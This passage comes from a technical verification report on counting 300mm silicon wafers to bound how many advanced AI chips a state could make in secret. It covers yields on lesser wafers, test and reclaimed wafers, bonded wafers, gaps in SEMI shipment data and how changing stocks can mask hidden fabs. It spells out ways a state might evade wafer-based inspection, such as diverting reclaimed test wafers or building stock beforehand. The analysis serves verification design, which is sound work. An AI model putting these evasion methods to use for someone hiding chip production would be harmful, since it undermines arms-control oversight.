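Memory is the largest of these. HBM makers want tightly specified polished wafers, and makers of newer flash memory increasingly do too. SUMCO's *4Q-2024 Results* (2025) describes NAND made by bonding a wafer of memory cells to a wafer of control circuits, and image sensors that combine one wafer of pixels with two of logic. Bonding needs very flat surfaces. Hashimoto said that stacking NAND this way had turned out harder than SUMCO expected and takes relatively advanced wafers. These products also make it harder to separate memory wafers from logic wafers, since a company that makes only memory may buy wafers for logic circuits.

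An epitaxial layer doesn't reliably identify a leading-edge wafer either. Okmetic's *300 mm Epitaxial (EPI) silicon wafers* lists logic, memory, power, imaging and advanced packaging as uses for epitaxial wafers. Manufacturers often use them for mature logic chips and for power chips, which are now moving from 200mm to 300mm wafers. Some designs for future three-dimensional DRAM would start with more than a hundred thin epitaxial layers.

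Fabs also buy high-grade wafers that will never become chips, such as "premium" wafers for demanding checks. A wafer maker with spare leading-edge capacity can also fill an ordinary order with better wafers than the customer asked for. SUMCO may have little reason to do this now, because its newer lines are busy while its older ones are not, but another maker might.

Even Hashimoto's estimate of 500,000 wafers a month for advanced logic includes wafers for phone and laptop processors, which fabs make from the same type of blank wafer as AI chips.

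### Whether advanced logic needs the tightest wafer

If advanced logic could be made only on leading-edge wafers, a count of those would still give a valid ceiling, though a loose one. Hashimoto's remarks differ on whether it can be made on other wafers. In November 2025 he said that conventional equipment cannot produce wafers for AI logic. In February 2026 he said that Chinese chipmakers could use prime wafers from Chinese suppliers if they did not mind poor yields, and that their government instructs them to use these wafers regardless. The two remarks are consistent if the earlier one was about wafers that a commercial customer would accept. He was also talking about Chinese chipmaking in general rather than SMIC's 7nm-class lines, and he had an interest in stressing the quality of SUMCO's products.

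A simple model shows how yields depend on the wafer. Suppose a lesser wafer has N extra defects that each ruin a chip, scattered at random over its area S. A chip of area A escapes all of them with probability

> e^(−A N / S)

The yield falls to that fraction of what it would have been on a good wafer:

| Extra fatal defects per wafer | Yield kept, 800 mm² processor | Yield kept, 100 mm² chip |
| ---: | ---: | ---: |
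| 10 | 89% | 99% |
| 50 | 57% | 93% |
| 200 | 10% | 75% |

Defects ruin a larger share of large AI processors than of smaller chips because each processor covers more of the wafer. A state could reduce this loss by splitting a processor into several smaller chips, or by designing it to work with some faulty cores switched off, as commercial AI chips already do.

The wafer from Silicon Valley Microelectronics may have up to 50 particles of 120 nanometres or larger. A rule of thumb in yield modelling is that the number of particles above a given size is inversely proportional to the square of that size, so the same wafer would have about 1,800 particles of 20 nanometres or larger. If a tenth of those each ruined a chip, the yield of an 800-square-millimetre processor would fall to 13 per cent of normal. But if the fab washed off nine in ten of the harmful particles before it started making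 chips, the yield would be 82 per cent of normal. The specification alone is therefore not enough to estimate the yield, which also depends heavily on cleaning.

Flatness is harder to correct after delivery, but a buyer can measure a large batch of ordinary wafers, keep the flattest for leading-edge chips, and use the rest for older ones. It can also discard the chips nearest the wafer's edge, where roll-off is worst.

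A chipmaker can add the epitaxial layer itself. Advanced logic fabs already use epitaxy to grow parts of their transistors, so their engineers know the technique, though they might need different reactors to cover whole wafers. If one chamber handles 10 wafers an hour for 600 hours a month, nine chambers could supply a line of 50,000 wafer starts a month. The fab would then order only polished wafers. Orders for heavily boron-doped polished wafers might reveal this, since few chips use such wafers without an added layer. But a fab can also grow the layer on ordinary lightly doped wafers, which DRAM makers buy in large numbers.

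Using poor wafers in a hidden fab would mainly require more machine time. At 13 per cent of normal yield, the fab has to process nearly eight times as many wafers to make the same number of processors. That could be impractical if the state has only a few advanced lithography machines. At 82 per cent it needs 22 per cent more wafers, which a government determined to have the chips would probably accept. Counting only leading-edge wafers therefore limits how efficiently a state can make advanced chips in secret, but not how many it can make.

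### What inspectors could separate

Inspectors can learn more about a wafer's intended use from some documents than from the wafer itself. SUMCO's long-term agreements don't help, because they fix the total volume without dividing it between leading-edge and older grades. Hashimoto explained that when the parties signed, nobody knew what the split would be. Individual orders and their attached specifications would show the grade, if inspectors could get them from suppliers.

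A wafer's destination can also be misleading. TSMC had planned to make 12nm to 28nm chips at its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, but Hashimoto noted that it had switched the plant to 3nm production. An inspector who assumed that every wafer sent to Kumamoto was for older chips would have been wrong. Conversely, leading-edge epitaxial wafers going to a fab that declares only 28nm production would be a useful lead.

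Inspectors who have a wafer can measure most of the properties a buyer specifies. SEMI's standard for epitaxial wafers refers to an infrared test that measures the thickness of a lightly doped layer on heavily doped silicon. The test relies on light reflecting from the boundary between the layer and the base, and very little does if the two have similar doping. Inspectors may then have to damage the wafer to measure the layer, for instance by grinding it at a shallow angle and staining the exposed layers.

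| Distinction | From orders and specifications | From measuring a blank wafer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epitaxial or polished | Yes, when bought; not if the fab adds the layer later | Usually |
| Thick-layer power wafer or wafer for logic | Yes | Yes |
| Leading-edge or mature grade | Yes, for the grade ordered | Yes, for quality; not for use |
| Advanced logic or DRAM | Usually | Only a likely answer |
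| HBM or ordinary DRAM | Only if the buyer orders them separately | No |
| AI processor or phone processor | No | No |

Measurement works best for ruling wafers out. SEMI's standard treats layers thicker than 25 micrometres as meant for discrete devices, such as single power transistors, with features generally larger than a micrometre. Inspectors could reasonably leave wafers with such layers out of a count for advanced logic, after checking samples to confirm the labels. They would still have to count ordinary polished wafers for DRAM or mature logic, which make up much of the 300mm supply, because a fab could use those for advanced chips, though with lower yield.

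## Wafers that do not become chips, and wafers used more than once

A fab that buys 1,000 new wafers may use only about 800 for products. Most of the rest go through its machines as test wafers, and reclaim companies clean many of these so the fab can reuse them. Some wafers support or connect chips but carry no transistors. Inspectors can deduct wafers used in any of these ways from the wafer bound only if they can confirm the use.

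### What test wafers do

Fabs use monitor wafers to measure how well a machine is working, and dummy wafers to fill it or prepare it for product wafers. The same blank wafer can be used for either purpose.

A batch furnace heats a hundred or more wafers in a vertical stack. Temperature and gas flow at the top and bottom differ from those in the middle, so operators put dummy wafers at both ends and in any empty slots. They also place a few monitor wafers along the stack and measure the film that grows on each one.

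After cleaning a deposition chamber, technicians run dummies through it until film has coated the walls, because bare walls would affect the first product wafers. They then run a monitor through the chamber, measure the film deposited on it and count the particles it has picked up. They test etching machines by measuring how fast they remove a known film. In lithography, they coat blank wafers with photoresist, a light-sensitive material, to check the coating's thickness and the machine's focus. In polishing, they use dummies to break in each new pad and monitors to measure how quickly the pad removes material.

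A fab may use tens of thousands of test wafers a month or more, according to *Advances in Test Wafer Reclaim Technology*, a paper on stripping films from them. Many of these are the same wafers being reused. Semiconductor Digest's *ISMI targets non-product wafer reduction* (2008), an article from an industry consortium, describes how fabs reuse a wafer until it fails a criterion and then downgrade it to a less demanding use. At that time fabs tracked product wafers individually by computer, but staff moved test wafers by hand and kept few records of them. Newer fabs are more automated, but inspectors should check how well a fab tracks its test wafers before relying on its figures.

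### How many test wafers a fab needs

Chipmakers rarely publish how many test wafers they use per product wafer, so the best available estimate is a world average calculated from market totals.

MarketPublishers' *Global Test Wafers Market Growth 2026-2032* puts sales of test wafers at $1.82 billion in 2025, and TechInsights' *Silicon Wafer 300mm Drives Long-Term Growth* puts sales of all silicon wafers at $13.4 billion, so test wafers made up about 14 per cent of revenue. They are usually cheaper than prime wafers, and if they sold for two-thirds of the average price, they made up about 20 per cent of wafers sold. The test wafer figure comes from a seller of market reports that doesn't explain its method, and both figures cover every wafer size, so 14 to 20 per cent is only a rough range for test wafers' share of new 300mm wafers.

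Fabs also use reclaimed wafers in addition to new test wafers. According to a company estimate reported by TrendForce, world output of reclaimed wafers was due to rise from 1.32 million a month in 2023 to 1.74 million in 2024. If the fabs that use most of them ran at 80 per cent of the 10 million wafer starts a month given in TechInsights' *300mm Fab Capacity to Surpass 10M Wafers per Month in 2025* (2025), they used about 22 reclaimed wafers for every 100 product wafers. With new test wafers included, the total is roughly 40 to 50 test wafers per 100 product wafers. This excludes wafers that fabs clean and reuse themselves.

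Individual fabs can be far from the average. *Minimizing The Risk Qualification Test Wafers Have On The Manufacturing Readiness* (Howe, 2001), a thesis based on work at an Intel fab in Massachusetts, distinguishes test wafers that qualify a new machine from those that check that a working machine is still within its limits. A fab that is still installing machines uses only the first kind and makes no products, so for some months every wafer it receives is a test wafer. Advanced fabs need more checks per product wafer than mature ones because each wafer passes through more steps and the tolerances are tighter.

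The ratio of test wafers to product wafers also depends on how busy the fab is. Suppose a line that can start 50,000 product wafers a month uses 10,000 test wafers on scheduled checks, however much it produces, plus one for every five product wafers. At full output it uses 20,000 test wafers, or 40 per 100 product wafers. At half output it uses 15,000, or 60 per 100. If the fab were secretly running at full output but declared only half, it would appear to use 80 per 100. An unusually high ratio is therefore a reason to look more closely, though a fab that is short of orders or adding machines would also have one.

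Howe describes two practices that complicate the count at a new fab. Intel prepared some test wafers at one site for use at another, so a wafer could be recorded at one fab and discarded at a different one. After the machines passed their individual checks, the new fab also processed a batch of wafers from start to finish and counted the working processors on each. A fab could record these as qualification wafers, but inspectors should count them as wafer starts because they carry real chips.

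### How reclaim works

Reclaim companies follow broadly the same sequence:

1. **Sorting.** The company gives each batch a number that links it to the customer's shipment, as Semiconductor Digest describes, and groups the wafers by their films, dopants and defects. It may also measure their thickness and resistivity.
2. **Stripping.** Chemicals or abrasives remove the films. Each film may need its own chemical. *Process for recovering substrates*, an American patent from the 1990s, notes that a common mixture of nitric and hydrofluoric acid removes most films but also eats the silicon unevenly, so that the thickness of a 200mm wafer could vary by 20 to 40 micrometres.
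3. **Removing damaged silicon.** Earlier processing may have driven dopants into the surface, so some silicon has to go as well. Grinding between iron plates leaves deep cracks, which the company must then etch and polish away. The patented method uses a plastic pad and an abrasive slurry, which take only 2 to 5 micrometres off the original wafer and leave shallower cracks. Hot potassium hydroxide then dissolves the cracked layer.
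4. **Repolishing.** The company polishes one or both faces back to a mirror finish.
5. **Cleaning.** Chemical baths remove particles and metals. Copper is a particular concern because it spreads quickly through silicon and can contaminate a fab's machines.
6. **Inspection.** Instruments check thickness, flatness, resistivity and particles, and the company sends the wafers that pass back to the fab.

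Wafers with little surface damage, such as those that have carried only photoresist, need much less work to reclaim. Seiren's *Wafer Reclaim* recommends a chemical process without polishing for them. This leaves more particles than polishing would, but it doesn't change the wafer's thickness or flatness.

With polishing, the number of cycles depends mainly on how much silicon each one removes:

> cycles = (starting thickness − thinnest the fab accepts) / thickness lost per cycle

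The patent limits removal to 30 micrometres per cycle. If a new wafer is 775 micrometres thick and the fab accepts nothing below 650, it can go through four such cycles. At 25 micrometres per cycle it can go through five, the maximum given on Silicon Valley Microelectronics' page *Polishing & Reclaim*. The Japanese company RS Technologies says in its *Financial Results FY2026 1Q* (2026) that it can reclaim a wafer more than ten times, which on the same assumptions means removing about 12 micrometres or less each time.

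Thickness is therefore partial evidence of a wafer's past use. A 700-micrometre wafer on a product line has probably been reclaimed, unless the fab ordered it at that thickness.

### Who reclaims wafers

RS Technologies estimates its own share of the 300mm reclaim market at about 31 per cent. It had capacity for 690,000 wafers a month in 2025, which suggests a world total of about 2.2 million. Its plans, in wafers a month, are as follows:

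| Plants | 2026 | 2028 |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Sanbongi, Japan | 380,000 | 520,000 |
| Tainan, Taiwan | 330,000 | 570,000 |
| Shandong, China | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| **Total** | **760,000** | **1,190,000** |

RS Technologies' main competitors include three Taiwanese companies, Phoenix Silicon, Kinik and Scientech. Chen and Kuo reported in *Phoenix Silicon International pushes monthly capacity to 1.2M wafers by 2026* that Phoenix Silicon planned to reach 1.2 million wafers a month by 2026. That would exceed RS Technologies' capacity, but Phoenix also thins wafers for other companies, so the figure may include thinning as well as reclaim. *Global Reclaim Wafer Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032*, another market report, lists Kinik among the leading firms and puts the top five's combined market share at more than 74 per cent.

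This concentration would help a verifier more outside China than inside it. Only 1.4 per cent of the 300mm wafers in RS Technologies' reclaim business go to China. If Chinese fabs used reclaimed wafers at the world rate, they would need more than 500,000 a month, and most would have to come from Chinese plants or the fabs themselves. In RS Technologies' *Transcript of the Results Briefing for the Second Quarter of 2026* (2026), a director said that Chinese reclaim companies were investing on a large scale.

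One of these is an Anhui subsidiary of Ferrotec, the Japanese group from which the wafer maker CCMC grew. Bridge Report's *Ferrotec the Full-Year Earnings Results for the Fiscal Year ended March 2026* (2026) shows that the group's sales of reclaimed wafers rose 71 per cent in a year to 4.9 billion yen. RS Technologies' revenue and capacity imply a price of roughly 2,000 to 3,000 yen a wafer. At that price, Ferrotec would have sold between 135,000 and 200,000 reclaimed wafers a month.

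Fabs can also reclaim wafers themselves. *Silicon Reclaim Wafer Market Forecast*, a 2017 SEMI article by Chamness, reported that TSMC had taken much of its reclaim in-house in 2015. Inspectors would find no reclaim invoices for those wafers and have to rely on TSMC's internal records.

Reclaim companies also sell wafers that did not come from the buyer. About 30 per cent of RS Technologies' reclaim revenue comes from test wafers that missed their specification, which it buys on the open market, polishes and sells as new. These sales brought in 9.4 billion yen in 2025, which at 5,000 yen each would be 1.9 million wafers. A fab could therefore obtain many usable blanks without appearing in any wafer maker's sales records. Inspectors tracing the sources of a country's wafers also need reclaim companies' sales records.

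### Whether these wafers could carry saleable chips

Reclaimed wafers can be made into chips on older processes, as SEMI's standard for reclaimed wafers allows. The patent's stated aim is to produce a reclaimed wafer that meets the standards for commercial circuits.

The best test wafers come close to the quality that advanced chips need, because a monitor wafer already covered in 20-nanometre particles can't show whether a machine adds more. Semiconductor Digest's article describes test wafers as almost the same quality as production wafers. In *wafer reclaim*, Pure Wafer, the largest reclaim provider in North America, calls its reclaimed wafers "production-ready" and offers particle counts down to 19 nanometres, about as small as the particles counted on wafers for advanced logic.

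A wafer with a low particle count may still be unsuitable for leading-edge chips. Repeated polishing tends to round off the wafer's edge, and repeated heating causes oxygen in the silicon to form specks that can weaken or warp the wafer. Polishing also removes any epitaxial layer, though a fab with the right reactor can grow another. Copper that has diffused deep into the silicon is hard to remove completely.

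The risk therefore varies widely among test wafers. A new high-grade monitor, or one that has carried only photoresist, could probably go into a 7nm-class line with a modest loss of yield. A furnace dummy on its fifth reclaim might be good enough for a mature chip but a poor choice for a large AI processor. Chipmakers have little reason to try either, since a blank costs so little compared with a finished wafer, but a state that could not buy enough new wafers might accept the risk.

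Product wafers that fail partway through processing can also be reclaimed and reused. Kinik's *What is reclaimed wafer?* says its reclaimed wafers come from monitors and dummies rather than defective products, but the patent describes reclaim companies receiving rejected product wafers too. A fab that declares 10,000 scrapped wafers should be able to show inspectors where they went.

Reclaim is less of a problem than it first appears, because each blank can become saleable chips only once. A fab can start the same blank many times, but cutting out the finished chips destroys the wafer. Reclaim can therefore raise the number of wafer starts far above the number of blanks the state has obtained, but not the number of finished wafers.

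Reclaiming wafers can help a state cheat even if it never makes a chip on a reclaimed wafer. If a fab reclaims its test wafers more often, it needs fewer new wafers for testing and can use the ones it saves for products. Fabs already reclaim test wafers to save money. Chamness reports that reclaim volumes grew by 18 per cent in 2013 while shipments of new silicon hardly changed, and several reclaim companies said that many customers had found ways to buy fewer new test wafers.

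### Carriers, interposers and bonded wafers

World wafer shipments rose by 13.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, mostly because of AI and a recovery in industrial demand. SEMI said bonding and advanced packaging also supported demand for 300mm polished wafers, according to Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026), but gave no separate figure for these uses. Wafers used this way end up in or around finished chips, but counting finished chips would miss them.

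Carriers are the simplest case. Before packaging, manufacturers grind many wafers down to less than a tenth of their original thickness, which makes them too fragile to handle. A carrier made of silicon or glass supports each one until the work is done. Manufacturers can reuse carriers, so they use up far fewer carriers than the number of wafers they thin.

Interposers can use more silicon than the processors they carry. An AI accelerator might have two 800-square-millimetre processors and their memory on a silicon interposer of 2,500 square millimetres. With no waste, one wafer would yield 44 pairs of processors or 28 interposers, so the manufacturer would need about 1.6 interposer wafers for every processor wafer. Many newer packages need much less silicon for this purpose because they replace the large interposer with small silicon bridges.

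Bonding joins whole wafers permanently. Some of the newest logic processes put the power wiring behind the transistors. The fab bonds the front of the wafer to a second wafer, then grinds away most of the first to reach the back of the transistors. The second wafer has no transistors but stays in the product.

| Product | Blanks per finished wafer |
| --- | ---: |
| Ordinary chip | 1 |
| Flash memory with separate cell and control wafers | 2 |
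| Logic with power wiring on the back | 2 |
| Image sensor with one pixel wafer and two logic wafers | 3 |

If a memory maker reports 100,000 finished wafers of bonded flash and inspectors assume one blank for each, another 100,000 blanks will seem to be missing. Inspectors can resolve this more easily than a dispute about test wafers, because they can cut open a sample chip and see how many pieces of silicon it contains. Interposers are also easy to identify, since they have wiring but usually no transistors.

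### How far the bound moves

Suppose a country's fabs receive a million new 300mm wafers in a year, export none and keep their stocks steady. If 17 per cent of the new wafers go to testing, the middle of the range above, 830,000 are left for products. At 22 reclaimed wafers per 100 product wafers, reclaim companies return about 180,000. The fabs therefore use test wafers about 350,000 times, 170,000 of them new and 180,000 reclaimed.

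The wafer bound adds every reclaimed wafer and subtracts every test use. If a fab tests with a wafer, reclaims it and tests with it again, the bound adds one and subtracts two, which correctly leaves one fewer blank for chips.

The table, in thousands of wafers, assumes that inspectors accept the declared 830,000 starts and know the number of new wafers exactly.

| What inspectors know | Wafer bound | Room for hidden starts |
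| --- | ---: | ---: |
| All reclaim and all test use | 830 | 0 |
| All reclaim and half of test use | 1,005 | 175 |
| All reclaim but no test use | 1,180 | 350 |
| Neither, assuming five reclaims per new test wafer | 1,850 | 1,020 |

The limits in the last two rows are much looser than they need to be, because inspectors care about finished chips and each blank can carry those only once. If the fabs started the year with 90,000 used test wafers in circulation, the million new wafers would bring the total to 1,090,000 blanks. If 830,000 of those became declared products, at most 260,000 could have become hidden ones, however often anyone reclaimed them. Inspectors would have to add to this limit any declared starts that the fabs scrapped, unless they saw those wafers destroyed.

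Counting blanks this way also requires less information, since inspectors don't need a record of every test. If they find 90,000 used wafers still in circulation at the end of the year, the ceiling falls to 170,000. To lower it further, they have to confirm what happened to the wafers the fabs retired. Shinryo Corporation's *Technical Information Sheet* describes a Japanese reclaim business that sells wafers it can no longer reclaim as material for solar cells and other silicon products. Inspectors could count such wafers and watch the company break them.

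A state could not divert all 170,000 new test wafers to chips, because its fabs still need to test their machines. In the example, the fabs buy about one new test wafer for each reclaimed one, so the average wafer goes through outside reclaim only about once. If they reclaimed each wafer five times, they could run the same 350,000 tests with 58,000 new wafers and free 112,000 for chips. With ten reclaims each, they would need 32,000 and free 138,000. The freed wafers would equal 13 to 17 per cent of declared starts, which is enough to matter, and some would be good enough for advanced logic.

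Reclaim plants would have to process 60 to 80 per cent more wafers to make this possible. If inspectors saw reclaim rise that much without a matching rise in declared production, they would have good reason to ask what the fabs had done with their new test wafers. The fabs might have bought fewer, as many reportedly did in 2013, and inspectors could check this against the wafer makers' sales records.

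## Matching wafer shipment figures to fab wafer starts

If the published figures were complete, the new 300mm wafers shipped in a year would equal the wafers that fabs started, plus new test wafers and any growth in stocks. In the 2025 figures, the two sides differ by at least 10 million wafers and perhaps more than 20 million. The shipment figures omit most Chinese wafer makers, and fabs' starts have to be guessed from their capacity.

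### What SEMI counts

The most widely used shipment figures come from SEMI's Silicon Manufacturers Group, which collects them from its members. Any SEMI member that makes polysilicon, silicon crystals or wafers can join the group (SEMI, 2026). Chinese companies could therefore take part, but Silverado reports that the data come mostly from non-Chinese producers.

Each quarter the group publishes a single total for the area shipped, covering all diameters and including new test wafers and unpolished wafers. SEMI counts shipments to end users, so a wafer that one maker sells to another for finishing should be counted only once. The table gives the series in million square inches (MSI), with the latest quarter as reported by Evertiq.

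| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Total |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 2020 | 2,920 | 3,152 | 3,135 | 3,200 | 12,407 |
| 2021 | 3,337 | 3,534 | 3,649 | 3,645 | 14,165 |
| 2022 | 3,679 | 3,704 | 3,741 | 3,589 | 14,713 |
| 2023 | 3,265 | 3,331 | 3,010 | 2,996 | 12,602 |
| 2024 | 2,834 | 3,035 | 3,214 | 3,182 | 12,265 |
| 2025 | 2,896 | 3,327 | 3,313 | 3,437 | 12,973 |
| 2026 | 3,275 | 3,573 | 3,756 | – | – |

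Shipments fell by 17 per cent between 2022 and 2024. They did not pass the 2022 peak until the third quarter of 2026.

The published series has no breakdown by diameter, grade or destination, so it cannot limit estimates of any one country's production. A verifier would need the members' own reports to SEMI, or the sales records behind them.

Even the annual total is slightly uncertain. NSIG's annual report summary of April 2026 gives SEMI's total for 2025 as 12,973 MSI, but NSIG's reply to the Shanghai exchange three months later gives 12,898 MSI. The company doesn't explain the change. The difference is only 0.6 per cent, but that is about 680,000 wafers of 300mm.

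### From square inches to 300mm wafers

The 2025 total would equal about 118 million wafers if all of the area were 300mm. Estimating the actual number of 300mm wafers requires knowing their share of the area.

Eswin's prospectus of April 2025 cites SEMI for a share of more than 75 per cent in 2024. An earlier draft of the prospectus gave more than 70 per cent for 2023. NSIG adds that, according to SEMI, the area of wafers of 200mm and smaller fell by about 3.5 per cent in 2025. Taking the 2024 share as exactly 75 per cent gives:

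> smaller wafers in 2024: 12,265 × 25% ≈ 3,066 MSI
>
> smaller wafers in 2025: 3,066 × 0.965 ≈ 2,959 MSI
>
> 300mm wafers in 2025: 12,973 − 2,959 ≈ 10,014 MSI, or about 91 million wafers

That is 77 per cent of the area, or 7.6 million wafers a month. This figure is a minimum, because the share in 2024 was "more than" 75 per cent. If the true share in 2025 was 80 per cent, SEMI's members shipped 95 million 300mm wafers that year. At a 77 per cent share, shipments in the record third quarter of 2026 come to about 8.8 million wafers a month.

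Test wafers do not become chips. If new test wafers made up 14 to 20 per cent of the 91 million, the range estimated earlier from market totals, 73 to 79 million wafers were left for products.

### Why capacity is a poor guide to wafer starts

No public source adds up the world's wafer starts. Analysts publish fab capacity instead, and their figures differ.

SEMI expects world 300mm capacity to grow by 7 per cent a year from the end of 2024, reaching 11.1 million wafers a month in 2028. These figures imply capacity of about 8.5 million a month at the end of 2024 and 9.1 million a year later, which averages about 8.8 million a month in 2025, or 105 million for the year. By TechInsights' estimate, capacity passed 10 million a month in 2025. The two estimates differ by about 15 million wafers a year, possibly because SEMI and TechInsights define capacity differently.

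Some of the uncertainty comes from how SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) is compiled. Analysts build the total fab by fab from company filings, spending plans, investor presentations and production schedules, and fill the gaps with their own estimates. The report tracks 424 fabs and production lines, including research and pilot lines. In the roughly three months since the previous edition, the analysts revised 163 entries and added 14. SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026) uses the same method for 1,612 facilities of all wafer sizes, including 150 that have not begun volume production. Both reports help equipment makers find customers, but they are unlikely to include a fab that nobody has announced.

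The forecast for China's 300mm capacity in 2026 has risen by a third, while the forecast for the world total has barely changed. SEMI (2023) expected worldwide capacity of 9.6 million wafers a month, 2.4 million of it in China. The forecast that NSIG cites puts China at 3.21 million, while SEMI's growth rates imply a world total of about 9.7 million at the end of 2026. An estimate of China's wafer needs based on the older forecast would have been about 800,000 a month too low.

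Even a correct capacity figure gives only the number of wafers a fab could start. Fabs run below capacity when orders are weak, and a new line may have its machines installed months before it is ready for production. Fabs with capacity for 3.21 million wafers a month start 30.8 million a year at 80 per cent utilisation and 36.6 million at 95 per cent, a difference of 1.9 million wafers for every five percentage points.

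Capacity also depends on what the fab is making. If a fab's lithography machines can make 1.5 million exposures a month, it can process 50,000 wafers a month when each needs 30 exposures, but only 25,000 when each needs 60. Companies therefore calculate capacity for an assumed mix of products, and can exceed it if the real mix is simpler. In 2025, Hua Hong reported utilisation above 100 per cent in several quarters, while SMIC reported about 90 to 96 per cent. Both companies' figures combine 200mm and 300mm fabs.

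A different problem with estimates of wafer demand is that they may include new test wafers as well as product wafers. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, SEMI forecast that fabs would need more than 10 million 300mm wafers a month in 2026, including 3 million in China. If all 3 million are product wafers, China's fabs will run at 93 per cent of capacity. If 17 per cent are new test wafers, the fabs will start only 2.5 million product wafers a month, or 78 per cent of capacity.

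### How many wafers are missing from SEMI's figures

There are several ways to estimate how many 300mm wafers SEMI's figures leave out, and none is precise.

Market shares offer one way to estimate how many wafers SEMI's figures miss. *Xi'an Eswin Material (688783.SH): New Share Coverage Research* (2025), a Chinese stockbroker's note, puts the five largest wafer makers at about 80 per cent of world 300mm shipments in 2024. If only those five reported to SEMI, and their share was the same in 2025, the 91 million wafers in SEMI's figures were 80 per cent of 114 million, and 23 million were missing. Some smaller companies probably report too, which would reduce the gap. But the five companies' share had fallen from more than 85 per cent in 2023, and if it fell again in 2025, the gap would be larger.

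Another method starts from Chinese demand. Goldman Sachs forecast that wafer plants in China would meet 45 per cent of the country's 300mm demand in 2025. If demand was close to 3 million wafers a month, those plants supplied about 16 million to Chinese fabs during the year. They also exported some.

The third way is to work back from world capacity. At 80 per cent utilisation, fabs with room for 105 million wafers would have started 84 million. If test wafers made up 17 per cent of all new wafers, the fabs would have needed 101 million in total, 10 million more than SEMI counted. At 90 per cent utilisation the gap is 23 million. With TechInsights' capacity figure instead of SEMI's, the gap would be 24 million at 80 per cent utilisation and 39 million at 90 per cent.

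| Method | 300mm wafers missing in 2025 |
| --- | ---: |
| Only the five largest makers report | 23 million |
| Plants in China meet 45% of Chinese demand | 16 million, plus exports |
| SEMI capacity, 80–90% utilisation | 10–23 million |
| TechInsights capacity, 80–90% utilisation | 24–39 million |

About 20 million seems a reasonable estimate, or 18 per cent of the world's new 300mm wafers. The last method is the weakest because it relies on a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers. Changes in stocks could also account for part of that difference.

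The gap looks at least as large for smaller wafers. SEMI's *200mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) puts 200mm capacity at 7.9 million wafers a month in 2026, up 3 per cent. At full capacity in 2025, those fabs would have used about 4,500 MSI of silicon, but SEMI's members shipped less than 3,000 MSI of all wafers smaller than 300mm. Many 200mm fabs were short of orders, which explains some of the difference. China also makes most of its own 200mm wafers, so many of the wafers used there would not have appeared in SEMI's data.

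SEMI (2024) forecast that capacity across all wafer sizes would equal 33.7 million 200mm wafers a month in 2025. Filling that capacity would take about 19,700 million square inches (MSI) of silicon a year, and SEMI's members shipped 66 per cent of that area.

Revenue figures don't show how many Chinese companies report to SEMI. SEMI's total of $11.4 billion for 2025 excludes silicon-on-insulator wafers, which have an insulating layer beneath the surface. Those brought in another $1.27 billion, according to SEMI figures that NSIG cites. TechInsights puts the total at $13.4 billion, about $0.7 billion more than SEMI's two figures combined. Nine Chinese companies alone earned $2.7 billion, so either SEMI's data include some of their sales or TechInsights also misses a large part of them. The two sources also disagree on growth, with SEMI reporting a 1.2 per cent fall in revenue and TechInsights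 a 0.7 per cent rise.

A verifier could not correct for the gap by adding a constant percentage, because the missing share is growing. If SEMI's coverage fell from 85 to 80 per cent of the world's wafers in a year while world shipments rose by 6 per cent, its series would show no growth. All of the growth would have come from companies outside the data, which are mostly in the country that a verifier would find hardest to inspect.

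### Stocks that hide or mimic production

A wafer maker records a shipment when the wafer leaves, but the fab may not use it for months. When wafer stocks are changing quickly, shipments are a poor measure of starts even if every supplier reports.

This happened after 2022. During the chip shortage, many chipmakers had signed long-term agreements to buy set volumes of wafers for several years, and these still applied when demand for chips fell. Keating (2026) writes in *Sumco Soars But Their Downturn Recovery Still Remains Very Much A Work In Progress* that customers had to keep ordering and accepting wafers they didn't need, so their wafer stocks soared. In May 2026 he found most stocks still close to record levels, though they were falling quickly for some products, such as 300mm wafers for high-end DRAM.

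NSIG, however, told the Shanghai exchange that annual agreements in the industry usually fix pricing rules and priority of supply but not volumes, and that binding orders cover only the next one to six months. Customers had kept more than 90 days of wafers in reserve when the market was strong, but cut this to between 45 and 60 days after late 2022. NSIG was explaining the short order books of two subsidiaries that make wafers of 200mm and smaller, so its account is compatible with Keating's, which is mainly about the large foreign producers and their long-term customers. But it means that some fabs were using up their reserves while others were accumulating wafers.

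In mid-2026 customers were still adjusting their inventories, and some were adding stock again because they were worried about supply, according to Quartr's summary of SUMCO's second quarter. Morningstar's *3436 - SUMCO Corp Analysis* (2026) lists a November note in which wafer producers see supply tightening but rule out new long-term agreements in the near future. The record shipments in the third quarter of 2026 may therefore include wafers that fabs bought as a precaution and had not yet started.

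Changes in wafer reserves can be large. A country that uses 3 million new wafers a month uses about 100,000 a day. If its fabs cut their reserves from 90 days of supply to 45–60 days, they can start 3 to 4.5 million wafers without receiving any new ones. If they later rebuild the reserves, they receive that many wafers without processing them.

The next table shows three situations a verifier might face, in millions of wafers over a year. "Declared use" includes product starts and test wafers.

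| | Honest state building stock | Hidden fab, steady stock | Hidden fab, falling stock |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Deliveries | 12.0 | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| Declared use | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Hidden use | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Change in stock | +1.0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| **Deliveries minus declared use** | **+1.0** | **+1.0** | **−0.5** |

An inspector who sees only deliveries and declared use cannot distinguish the honest state that is building stock from the state with a hidden fab and steady stock, because a million wafers seem to be unaccounted for in both cases. The state that is running down its stock looks the most innocent because its declared fabs used more wafers than they received, but it also has a hidden fab using a million a year. A state could prepare for this by openly building up stock before an agreement and citing supply worries, as real customers did in 2026.

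Adding up several years of figures reduces the error from changes in stock. A change equal to 45 days' use is 12 per cent of one year's use but only 2.5 per cent of five years' use. But waiting five years helps little if a hidden fab could make a dangerous number of chips in its first year.

Counting the stock is a better solution. New wafers typically travel in sealed boxes of 25, so inspectors could count boxes and open a random sample. They would have to visit the wafer makers' and distributors' warehouses as well as the fabs. Some suppliers store their own wafers at a customer's site and record the sale only when the customer takes them out of storage. Those wafers are in the fab building but may not yet appear in any sales figure.

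Inspectors who compare deliveries with finished wafers rather than wafer starts must also allow for wafers still in production. If a line starts 50,000 wafers a month and each takes three months to finish, about 150,000 wafers are in production at any time.

### Checking the figures against China's trade

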